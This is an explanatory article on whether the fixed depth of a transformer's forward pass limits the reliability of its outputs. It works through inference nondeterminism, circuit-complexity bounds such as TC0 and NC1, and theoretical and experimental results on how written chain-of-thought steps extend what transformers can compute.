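# Does a fixed number of processing steps limit how reliable transformer outputs are?

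## What happens in one pass, and what does "reliable" mean?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It passes a text once through a fixed stack of processing stages, called layers, to produce one small piece of new text, and repeats this run for each piece of the answer. Each run uses the same number of layers however hard the question is, which some researchers see as a basic limit. They claim that a single run takes a predictable amount of computation but doesn't guarantee a right answer, and that a model does better when it first works through a problem in written steps.

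Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that the amount of arithmetic in a run prevents language models, and the software agents built on them, from correctly carrying out or checking tasks beyond a certain complexity. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of SAP, told *Wired* that "there is no way they can be reliable", a remark Landymore repeated in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. Whether the limit on arithmetic makes them unreliable depends on what a run through the layers does and on which meaning of "reliable" is used.

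### From text to the next token

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. This starting vector is the sum of a part that depends on the token and a part that depends on its position in the text, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of the theory.

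Every layer then does two things. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case with the message "refund order please". The query at "please" scores 0.5 against the key for "refund", 1.0 against "order" and 0.2 against "please". After scaling, these scores become weights of 31, 44 and 25 percent, so the attention output at "please" draws more on "order" than on "please" itself.

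The feed-forward part of the layer processes each position separately. In the textbook version, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. The attention and feed-forward parts each add their result to the vector they received, and the sum goes to the next layer.

One run of the input through all the layers is a forward pass. At the top, the model compares the vector at the last position with a learned vector for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each candidate i a score z_i. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

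p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting outside the trained network. Hydari and Iqbal imagine a customer-service system with only four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. Scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 give probabilities of 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent at T = 1. The first token's probability rises to 87 percent at T = 0.5 and falls to 45 percent at T = 2.

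The network outputs these probabilities, and a separate procedure, the decoder, picks the token. Greedy decoding, which users get by setting the temperature to zero, always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so at T = 1 the toy system would escalate the case about one time in five. The decoder then appends the token to the text, and the next pass begins.

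### Up through the layers, and back only as text

Within a pass, layer 10 at any position computes from what layer 9 produced at that position and earlier ones. A result that first appears in layer 40 at the fifth token can feed layer 41 at the sixth token, but not layer 10. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe the possible routes as "up" or "right", meaning to a higher layer or to a later position. Information from a higher layer can return to the first layer only when the model writes a token and the next pass takes that token as input.

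This return route carries little information. A choice among 50,000 tokens conveys at most about 16 bits, while the vector at the top of the stack holds thousands of numbers. But it is the only route that lets a serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before, run for more steps than the height of the stack allows. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough serial computation has to pass through the model's written reasoning, which serves as its working memory.

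A model with 64 layers is ordinary in size. In *Computational depth is all you need*, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) put the leading models at around 100 layers, about where GPT-3 was six years earlier. Sikka and Sikka compare two prompts of 17 tokens each. One asks for an explanation of renewable energy, and the other asks which number, when squared, equals four times its double minus twelve. (Both 2 and 6 work.) They report that a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, performs exactly 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations on any input of that length. The 64-layer model likewise sends both prompts through 64 stages before the first token of its answer, even though the explanation can open with almost any sensible sentence and the puzzle takes several steps that build on each other.

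If the model first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, each token takes a pass of 64 stages, and each pass can start from the token that the previous one produced. The longest possible chain is therefore 1,000 × 64 = 64,000 stages, plus 64 more for the first token of the answer. The effective chain is shorter when a pass hardly builds on the previous one, as when the model writes the predictable second half of a stock phrase. A longer question doesn't raise the maximum in the same way, because it adds positions that the model processes in parallel without adding stages to each pass.

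Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that counting layers is only a convention, since it is unclear whether a small normalisation step should count as a layer, or whether an attention layer should count for more than a simple one. They instead count elementary operations, most of them on two numbers at a time, along the longest path that does not pass through readable text. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, this gives an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is here the number of tokens, or 11,662 at the longest input the model accepts. The logarithm appears because attention has to add up T numbers, and adding in pairs takes log₂ T rounds. Under this count, the depth of a pass grows with the input, but doubling the text adds only 20 steps to more than 11,000.

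Some recent models also run a group of layers more than once per token. Maier (2026) reports in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* that Z.ai's GLM-5.4 does this.

### Repeatable, accurate, guaranteed

A fixed number of operations makes the amount of computation in a pass predictable, but it doesn't determine whether the answer is reliable. "Reliable" can mean three things. A system is repeatable if the same input always gives the same output. It is accurate if it is usually right on questions of some kind. It is guaranteed if it is right on every input of that kind and someone can show this in advance. A program that answers "7" to every sum is repeatable but nearly always wrong. A correct sorting algorithm has all three properties, because we can prove that it sorts every list correctly.

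Repeatability and accuracy can differ widely, as a measure from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) shows. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they run each task several times, take the share p of successful runs, and score the consistency of the outcome as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks. If an agent solves the same 80 of 100 tasks in every run and always fails the other 20, its accuracy is 80 percent and its consistency is 1, the maximum. An agent that succeeds on every task in four runs out of five is also 80 percent accurate, but its consistency is 0.36. An agent that fails every task in every run also has a consistency of 1.

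Guarantees are harder to get than either. Rabanser and colleagues base their approach on engineering, where the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Such a target limits the error rate, which is weaker than requiring a correct output on every input, but ordinary tests of language models can't come close to showing even a rate that low. GAIA, one of the two test sets in their study, has 165 tasks, and a perfect score on that many independent tasks would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2 percent.

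*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, lists other things engineers ask for, including robustness and predictability. Robustness means the system still performs well when a question is rephrased or a tool fails, and predictability means it is right when it is confident. A user deciding whether to act on one answer may care most about predictability.

### Same question, different answer

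In theory, a forward pass is repeatable because it performs the same series of multiplications and additions whenever the weights, input and numerical conditions are the same. Sampling is repeatable in theory too, since its "random" draws come from a generator that produces the same series whenever it starts from the same seed. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so we would expect it to give identical text every time.

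On real servers, the same input often doesn't produce the same output. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips split up their sums. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two candidates are nearly tied. The chosen token then becomes part of the input for every token after it.

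Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, measured the effect. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference didn't affect accuracy. When the company replaced the server's routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

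The differences can matter more when a model reasons at length. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. The accuracy of one reasoning model (a model trained to write long reasoning before it answers) had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. The standard deviation was under 2 points for a comparable model without such training. Nine points is fewer than three of the 30 problems, and the same reasoning model's accuracy varied by only about one point on a set of 500. The length of its answers still varied by thousands of tokens. The variation on AIME'24 disappeared with 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic.

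The two groups disagree about the cause. Yuan and colleagues point to the order in which parallel threads on a chip finish their work. Thinking Machines Lab replies that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gives the same result to the last bit, and attributes the variation to changing batch size. Under either explanation, this is an engineering problem, and fixing it slows the server. In the company's speed test, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary server and 42 seconds on the faster of its two repeatable versions, a slowdown of about 60 percent. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the average slowdown to about 34 percent. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repeatability is a tractable problem, not a fundamental limit. Most users still don't get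 exact repeatability by default, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) describes the same batch effect.

Agents add further sources of variation. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it, and found low outcome consistency throughout. We can't attribute all of this inconsistency to the forward pass, because the reasoning models ran at their providers' default settings, which may include sampling, and agents use the web for GAIA tasks, where pages can change between runs.

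### Three claims in one

With repeatability set aside, the claim about fixed depth still bundles three statements, and researchers can test each separately:

- A fixed number of layers rules out some problems, whatever the weights.
- This limit causes errors that users see in practice.
- Written reasoning removes those errors.

The statement about ruling out problems is mathematical, and theorists approach it by comparing transformers with circuits of fixed depth. Sikka and Sikka instead compare the number of operations in a pass with the number a task needs. They estimate that a pass takes about N² × d operations, for a prompt of N tokens and vectors of d numbers, and conclude that a model must fail on tasks that need n³ steps or more, where n is the size of the problem inside the prompt. But n is smaller than N, so n³ can exceed N² × d only if n is larger than d, and d is 3,072 in the Llama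 model they measured. A cubic task on ten items takes about a thousand steps, while one pass over 17 tokens takes 109 billion operations. Too few total operations can't explain a failure on a problem that small, but too few sequential steps might, because the great majority of those operations run in parallel.

Experiments are needed to determine whether the limit causes errors in practice, because a wrong answer can also come from a missing fact, a method the model didn't learn in training, or an ambiguous question. To attribute errors to depth, an experimenter has to vary the number of dependent steps while keeping the rest of the task the same, and check whether errors begin when the number of steps exceeds the number of layers.

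Sikka and Sikka doubt that written reasoning helps enough, for two reasons. The first is that each pass of a reasoning model still does the same bounded amount of work. That is true, but the total work and the possible length of the chain of steps both grow with every token the model writes. Their second reason, that the token budget is far too small for many tasks, is stronger. Their example is the travelling salesperson problem, where confirming by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest requires comparing roughly 10¹⁷ routes. Dynamic programming, a textbook shortcut, finds the exact answer in a few hundred million steps. That is still far more than a model could write out before answering, though a model with access to a computer would only have to write the program.

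## Which problems can a fixed number of layers not solve?

To find out what a fixed number of layers rules out, theorists look for problems that an ordinary program solves easily, but only by taking many steps one after another. Failure to find the shortest route through many cities wouldn't reveal a limit specific to the layers, because no known method solves that problem quickly. Theorists then compare a forward pass with a Boolean circuit, an older model of computation in which depth has an exact definition.

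### Circuits of fixed depth

A Boolean circuit takes n bits and sends them through gates, each of which computes a simple function of the bits it receives. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1. The size of the circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation would take with unlimited parallel hardware.

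Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. Theorists classify problems by how fast the circuits have to grow with n. The classes relevant here all allow polynomial size, meaning at most about n^k gates for some fixed k.

| Class | Depth | Gates | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | fixed | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | adding two numbers |
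| TC0 | fixed | the same, plus majority gates | deciding whether more than half the bits are 1 |
| NC1 | proportional to log n | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | evaluating a logical formula |
| P | any | any | working out what follows from a list of if–then rules |

Each class contains those above it in the table. This assumes that one simple program can print the circuit for any n, a condition called uniformity. Without uniformity, a family's circuits could have built-in answers to a problem that no program can solve. TC0 is larger than AC0 because no AC0 family computes majority. Nobody has proved that NC1 is larger than TC0, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even the question of whether TC0 equals P is open.

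Many gates working in parallel can replace many sequential steps. For example, to check whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, a program would read the bits one at a time and flip a stored bit at every 1. A TC0 circuit can instead use threshold gates, which check whether at least k, or at most k, of their inputs are 1. (A majority gate with some constant inputs added can act as a threshold gate.) For every odd k, the circuit checks both conditions, and an AND gate outputs 1 if both hold, meaning that exactly k bits are 1. A single OR gate then outputs 1 if any of the AND gates does. The circuit has depth three regardless of the string's length.

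### Why a forward pass stays within TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if the number of bits it uses for each number grows no faster than log n, where n is the number of input tokens.

The proof builds a circuit that simulates the transformer. Suppose everything the model holds at one position fits into c × log₂ n bits. Those bits have only n^c possible settings, so a circuit can compute any function of them with a lookup table. The table has an AND gate for each setting and an OR gate for each output bit. Its depth is 3, counting the NOT gates at the start.

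Each layer needs three such tables in sequence. The first computes the attention score for a pair of positions, the second turns the score into a weight and multiplies it by a vector, and the third does the feed-forward computation. The circuit also adds up n numbers twice, once to total the scores and once to compute the weighted average, and these sums are why it needs threshold gates. If each sum has depth a, a layer has depth 9 + 2a, and a model with L layers has depth 3 + (9 + 2a) × L, where the extra 3 is for turning tokens into vectors. Neither a nor L grows with the input, so the circuit's depth is fixed.

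The assumption of log n bits of precision is generous, since real chips use 16 or 32 bits however long the text is. If the number of bits stays fixed, the class shrinks to AC0, according to results collected by Kolaitis and Sengupta, and on long enough inputs such a model provably can't decide which of two symbols is more common. With log n bits, the TC0 bound is close to exact, because transformers can compute everything in TC0 if their vectors may also get longer as n grows.

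The theorem covers only a single pass. It does not apply to a model that reads back its own output, so writing out intermediate steps may let a transformer solve more problems. Transformers train efficiently because they process all positions at once. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to this parallelism and speculate that any equally parallel design would have similar limits.

### Keeping track of five objects

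A model does state tracking when it keeps an exact record of something that changes with every item of the input. For example, a prompt might list n shuffles of five objects in a row, each one of the 120 ways to rearrange them, and ask for the final order. A program can solve this by storing the current order and updating it after each shuffle.

The updates can be combined in parallel. Two shuffles in a row amount to one combined shuffle, and the grouping doesn't change the result. With 1,024 shuffles, we can combine neighbours into 512 pairs, combine those into 256, and reach a single shuffle after 10 levels. This takes 1,023 combinations, as many as going through the list in order, but the longest chain of dependent steps falls from 1,023 to 10. Doubling the list adds one level. Each combination needs only a small circuit, so the depth grows with log n and the problem is in NC1.

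It is also as hard as anything in NC1, by a theorem David Barrington published in 1986. His construction turns logic gates into shuffles. Shuffle A moves the object in place 1 to place 2, from 2 to 3, from 3 to 4, from 4 to 5 and from 5 to 1. Shuffle B moves objects from 1 to 3, from 3 to 5, from 5 to 4, from 4 to 2 and from 2 to 1. If we do A, do B, undo A and undo B, every object ends up in a new place. If we leave out A and its undoing, the other two steps cancel and every object ends up where it started. The same happens if we leave out B and its undoing.

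Now let one bit determine whether we apply A and another whether we apply B. The objects move only if both bits are 1, so the four shuffles act as an AND gate. If an input comes from another gate, we can replace A or B with that gate's list of shuffles, relabelling the places where necessary. NOT takes one more fixed shuffle, and we can build OR from AND and NOT. Each level of gates makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth d becomes at most about 4^d shuffles. When d is proportional to log n, this number is polynomial in n.

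We can therefore rewrite every problem in NC1 as a list of shuffles, which makes the shuffle problem NC1-complete. If a TC0 circuit family could compose shuffles, it could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with fixed depth and log n precision can compose shuffles of five objects for lists of every length.

Five is the smallest number of objects for which this works. With two objects, each shuffle either swaps them or doesn't, so we only need to know whether the number of swaps is odd, which the threshold circuit above computes at depth three. Three and four objects also stay within TC0, because Barrington's trick of doing and undoing shuffles stops working after a few rounds of nesting.

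### Is TC0 still not separated from NC1?

Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, but in January *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) still called the separation unproven and gave composition in groups of this kind as a candidate for proving it. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) reported that nobody had even shown that any explicit problem needs more than polynomially many gates in threshold circuits beyond a small constant depth.

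Such statements can now go out of date within weeks, because AI systems have begun to settle old questions about circuits. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of OpenAI's results in theoretical computer science as of October 7, and none of their titles mentions this separation. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of the P ≠ NP conjecture. The proofs show that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a quantity that can count, for example, the ways to give n workers one job each when not everyone can do every job.

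Both use diagonalization, which should let them avoid an obstacle called the natural proofs barrier, as the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The same barrier stands in the way of bounds on threshold circuits, so the new methods may matter there too. But the result itself is about algebraic circuits and doesn't decide whether TC0 equals NC1.

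A day later, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, described further lower bounds from OpenAI and expected a proof of P ≠ NP before long, but mentioned no separation of TC0 from NC1. Whether the two classes differ still appears to be an open question in early December 2026. Because TC0 lies inside P, a proof of P ≠ NP would show that fixed-depth transformers can't solve the satisfiability problem (whether some choice of true and false makes a logical formula true). It wouldn't separate TC0 from NC1, however, so we still wouldn't know whether these transformers can handle the shuffles.

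*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) points out that proving a problem lies outside TC0 also establishes a limit on transformers. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside the version of TC0 with the strictest uniformity condition. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* that later work places transformers with log n precision inside that version. These transformers therefore cannot compute the permanent, but we learn little from this about depth in particular, because nobody expects an ordinary program to compute the permanent in polynomial time either.

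### A bound that needs no conjecture

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) avoids the open question for a task that is easy to program. It relies on the fact that positions in a text-generating model can't attend to later ones.

The task is a chain of lookups. The prompt contains L tables, then a starting value, then a query with several parts. The starting value determines which entry to look up in table 1. That entry and the first part of the query together determine which entry to look up in table 2, and so on up to table L, whose entry is the answer. Table L comes first in the prompt and the query comes last, so no information from the query can reach the positions that hold the tables.

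A model with L layers fails at this whenever

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

H is the number of attention heads, the separate attention computations that a layer runs in parallel. Each head works with d numbers of p bits, so the left side measures how much information one position can receive from others in a layer. A model with L + 1 layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads and with d growing only as a power of log n.

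The proof treats the layers as rounds of conversation between people who each hold one part of the prompt. In each round, the holder of a later part can question the holders of earlier parts, who reply with a limited number of bits and don't remember the questions. After each round, Chen and colleagues find a large set of possible tables that would all have led to the same messages. After L rounds, the person with the query still can't tell many versions of table L apart. Some of these versions require different answers, so that person must get at least one wrong.

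The limit comes from the reading direction as well as from depth. Encoders, transformers in which every position can attend to the whole input, need only about log L layers for the same task. A one-layer model that outputs each intermediate result can also solve it.

### How much extra depth is enough

The tree of shuffles suggests that a model needs only a few more layers each time the input doubles. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved this for all regular languages, the yes-or-no questions about a sequence that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can answer in one reading. Tracking five objects takes 120 states, one for each order. For an input of n tokens,

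4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. The proof uses an idealised form of attention that divides its weight equally among the positions with the highest score.

They obtained a similar result for graph connectivity, the question of whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. The model first records which points have a direct link. It then checks every possible midpoint to find all pairs connected by a path of up to two links, and uses those pairs to find paths of up to four links, then eight, and so on. This takes 18 + 2 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n points. Some attention heads have to look at both earlier and later parts of the input, which they can't do in ordinary language models.

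A transformer of moderate width probably needs a number of layers roughly proportional to log n to decide whether a graph of n points is connected. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) showed in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* that a transformer layer corresponds roughly to a round of communication in a network of computers with limited memory. Specialists in distributed computing conjecture that such a network needs a number of rounds proportional to log n even to tell one ring of n points from two rings of n/2, which would mean the transformer needs about that many layers.

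Making the model wider is a poor substitute for making it deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with fixed depth stays within TC0 even if the length of its vectors grows as any polynomial in n. Even logarithmic depth isn't enough for the hardest problems in P, such as drawing conclusions from if–then rules, unless circuits of very low depth can solve everything in P, which most theorists doubt.

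### Do the limits apply at real sizes?

All these impossibility results are about inputs that grow without limit, whereas a real model has a maximum input length. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, a study of benchmarks, calculated where the bound of Chen and colleagues begins to apply. Solving their inequality for n gives

n ≥ (H × d × p)^(2^(4L))

The language model Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, with 28 heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, so H × d × p is 57,344. This puts the threshold at about 10^(10^34.4) tokens, a number with more than 10^34 digits. For a related model with 64 layers, it is about 10^(10^77.8). Even for a single layer of the smaller model's width, the bound doesn't apply below 57,344^16, or roughly 10^76, tokens. Real models may fail at the lookup task with far fewer tokens, but the theorem doesn't show that they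 must.

The TC0 theorem gives no threshold. If we cap the input at a million tokens, a depth-3 circuit can solve any yes-or-no problem with one enormous lookup table. Only a limit on circuit size could then rule out any problem, and the theorem's limit, polynomial size, is loose at realistic sizes. A vector of 3,072 16-bit numbers has 2^49,152 possible settings. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the lookup table in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof would have about n^4,900 entries, where n is the prompt length, and this still counts as polynomial.

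Merrill and Sabharwal's later results also show what a model with a given number of layers could do. They calculate that 80 layers can recognize any regular language on inputs of up to about 440,000 tokens. That figure ignores the rounding up in their formula. With rounding, 80 layers are guaranteed to be enough for 2^18 = 262,144 tokens, about the length of a long book. For graph connectivity, they calculate that 32 layers can handle 128 points and 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion. In practice, input length becomes the limit long before depth does, because the construction needs n³ filler tokens for n points. These tokens have no relevant content and only give the model more positions to compute in. A graph of 128 points already needs about 2.1 million of them.

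The 1,024 shuffles would need 4 × 10 + 5 = 45 layers, if each shuffle takes one token. A 64-layer model could compose them in a single pass, given the right weights. If such a model gets the answer wrong, the theorems don't explain the error, and we have to check whether it learned a suitable method in training. Even at lengths where the theorems do apply, they don't predict an error on a particular question, because a model counts as failing to solve the problem if it gets even one list of shuffles wrong.

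Depth can still matter at ordinary lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal measured its effect by training small transformers on a version of the shuffle task limited to the 60 shuffles of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The models trained on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles and had to give the combined shuffle at every position. For each model size, the researchers recorded the furthest position with at least 95 percent accuracy, taking the best of several training runs.

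With the width held at 512, this length roughly doubled for every 4.8 layers added. The fitted curve gives about 23 shuffles for 6 layers and about 310 for 24. The formula guarantees only 16 for 24 layers, so the trained models needed fewer layers than the construction in the proof. Extra width helped much less. At 6 layers, each doubling of the width added about 7 shuffles. Both trends match the theory, but they come from small models trained only on shuffles, so we can't use them to predict the length at which a general language model would start to fail.

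## What do written intermediate steps add?

Written steps let a model store an intermediate result as text and start the next pass from it. In 2022 researchers noticed that language models solved simple logic and maths problems more often when the prompt included worked solutions or just an instruction to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained reasoning models to write these steps without a special prompt, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts.

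### Writing down the current order

A model that has to track five objects through a list of shuffles can write down their order after each one. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three shuffles: 2 3 1 4 5, then 1 2 4 3 5, then 5 4 3 2 1. Each number gives the previous position of the object now in that place. The first shuffle turns the starting order 1 2 3 4 5 into 2 3 1 4 5. The second swaps the third and fourth objects, giving 2 3 4 1 5, and the third reverses the row to 5 1 4 3 2.

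To write each new order, the model only has to find the previous order and the next shuffle in the text and combine them. However many shuffles the list contains, there are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible combinations, so a fixed number of layers is enough. For 1,024 shuffles, the model repeats this step 1,024 times. Each order takes about 7 bits to record and fits into a single token if the vocabulary has a token for each of the 120 orders.

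Li and colleagues describe writing a token as resetting its depth to zero, since the next pass receives it at the first layer. This helps only if the token carries a result. A row of dots carries no result, and they think this explains why models in an earlier experiment did no better after writing dots than when they answered directly. Ordinary reasoning text can also contain tokens that no later step uses. Quanta Magazine quotes a remark that a lot of this text "isn't even useful" and can be removed.

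The researchers trained small transformers on the shuffles in three ways. One group learned only the final answer. A second group also learned the intermediate orders, as extra outputs at the input positions, but couldn't read them back. The third wrote them out and read them back. Only the third group did the task well. Accuracy without written steps mostly stayed near 20 percent, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Written solutions give a model more to learn from as well as more serial computation. The second group served as a control because it got the extra training information without the extra serial computation, and that information alone didn't help.

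The results were similar for repeated squaring, where the model squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime, and repeats. Starting from 2 with the prime 997, the first four values are 4, 16, 256 and 731. With written steps, one layer was enough. For adding numbers modulo 7, which is easy to do in parallel, shallow models with the extra outputs also did well without written steps, at least on sequences of moderate length.

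### One token per gate

Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer with T written steps can compute whatever a Boolean circuit with T gates can compute, regardless of the circuit's depth. The model writes the output of one gate per token, in an order that puts every gate after its inputs.

Suppose a circuit negates bit 1 and then feeds the result and bit 2 into an AND gate. The model first writes the output of the NOT gate as a token. The vector at that token's position also records that the next gate is an AND and where to find its two inputs. Attention retrieves the two values, the feed-forward part computes their AND, and the model writes the result. Every gate takes the same small amount of work. The vectors need about log n entries to give each position its own label, and a fixed number of bits per entry is enough.

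In this proof the position vectors contain the circuit's wiring, so the weights can differ for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, instead build one transformer that works for all lengths. It imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape and moves left or right after each step. Each written token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved.

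The model has no tape, so it has to work out which symbol the machine would read next. In the method Kolaitis and Sengupta outline, the model adds up all past moves to find the machine's current position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol it wrote then.

A transformer can therefore do in t written tokens whatever a Turing machine can do in t steps. Written steps don't give unlimited power either, because an ordinary computer can imitate the transformer in roughly (t + n)² steps, where n is the length of the input. Each of the t + n tokens attends to all earlier ones, which is where the square comes from. If CoT(t) stands for the problems a transformer can solve with t written tokens, then

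TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

where TIME(t) stands for the problems a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and the right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors.

### How power grows with the number of steps

| Written tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer with fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| about log n | still only problems in TC0 |
| about n | all regular languages, including the shuffles |
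| about n² | also whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |

Logarithmically many steps add so little because a circuit can check every text the model might write. With two possible tokens at each step, 20 steps allow about a million texts. The circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. If the number of steps grows like log n, the number of texts is polynomial in n, so the circuit stays within TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved a looser bound, and they knew of no concrete problem for which so few steps would help.

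If the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input length n, the model can update its record once for every input item. When the model computes with log n bits of precision, the claim that these steps add power depends on the unproven assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. Li and colleagues prove the claim without that assumption for a fixed number of bits, as on real chips. A single pass is then limited to problems in AC0, which provably don't include determining whether a long string has an odd number of ones, while a model with about n written steps can solve this problem.

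The class P covers almost everything we would call efficiently solvable, but the chains of written steps may be very long. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n² steps requires a million written tokens. Their upper bound also implies that some problems need long chains. If a problem takes a Turing machine at least n⁶ steps, the model must write at least about n³ tokens, or about a million for an input of length 100.

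### What small models learned

These theorems show that suitable weights exist. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, tested whether training produces them. Their tasks were arithmetic expressions with 4 to 6 operators, systems of 3 to 5 linear equations, the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, and the least editing needed to turn one string into another. They trained small transformers on a million examples for each task and difficulty level, either with full written solutions or with the answers alone.

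Three-layer models that wrote out the solution got almost every answer right on all four tasks. Models with three to five layers that answered directly mostly stayed below 60 percent. More layers usually helped them, but their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got longer. A written solution for five equations is about 500 tokens long, so near-perfect accuracy means the model almost always wrote hundreds of tokens without a mistake that made the answer wrong. In a separate test on arithmetic, accuracy stayed above 95 percent when 30 percent of the training solutions lacked a step and contained a wrong token.

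Feng and colleagues also proved that a transformer with five layers of fixed width can write out correct solutions to arithmetic expressions of any length, and that four layers are enough for linear equations. If the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ, no model of fixed depth and polynomial width can give all these answers without intermediate steps. They stress that the total amount of calculation is modest, but it is hard to split into parts that can run in parallel.

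The experiment shows that ordinary training can find a working step-by-step procedure, which the proofs don't establish. It doesn't prove that the direct models had too few layers, because an expression with six operators is short and the models trained on written solutions were given far more information about how to get each answer.

### One long chain or many short ones

A model can also use extra tokens to make several independent attempts, then take a majority vote or have a checker pick the best one. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph problem to compare this approach with writing one longer chain of steps. The input lists the links of two separate networks in random order, followed by a starting point and two possible destinations. Only one destination is in the same network as the starting point, and the model has to identify it.

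One chain of polynomial length can solve this by searching the network step by step. Voting over polynomially many chains of constant length can't do much better than a coin toss, assuming that TC0 doesn't contain every problem solvable with log n bits of memory. A circuit of fixed depth can simulate each short chain, and the vote adds only another majority gate, so the whole procedure stays within TC0.

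Mirtaheri and colleagues compared chains of intermediate length using networks with a series of junctions, each connected to the next by a short route and a long route. They assumed that a model explores only by moving from points it has already visited to their neighbours. Suppose the network has d sections, each with a short route of l links and a long route of 2l links. A search that can visit slightly more than 2ld points almost always succeeds if d is large. If the limit is slightly below 1.5ld, each search does barely better than chance, and the number of runs needed for voting to be right two times out of three grows exponentially with d. Nobody has proved that transformers are limited to this kind of exploration.

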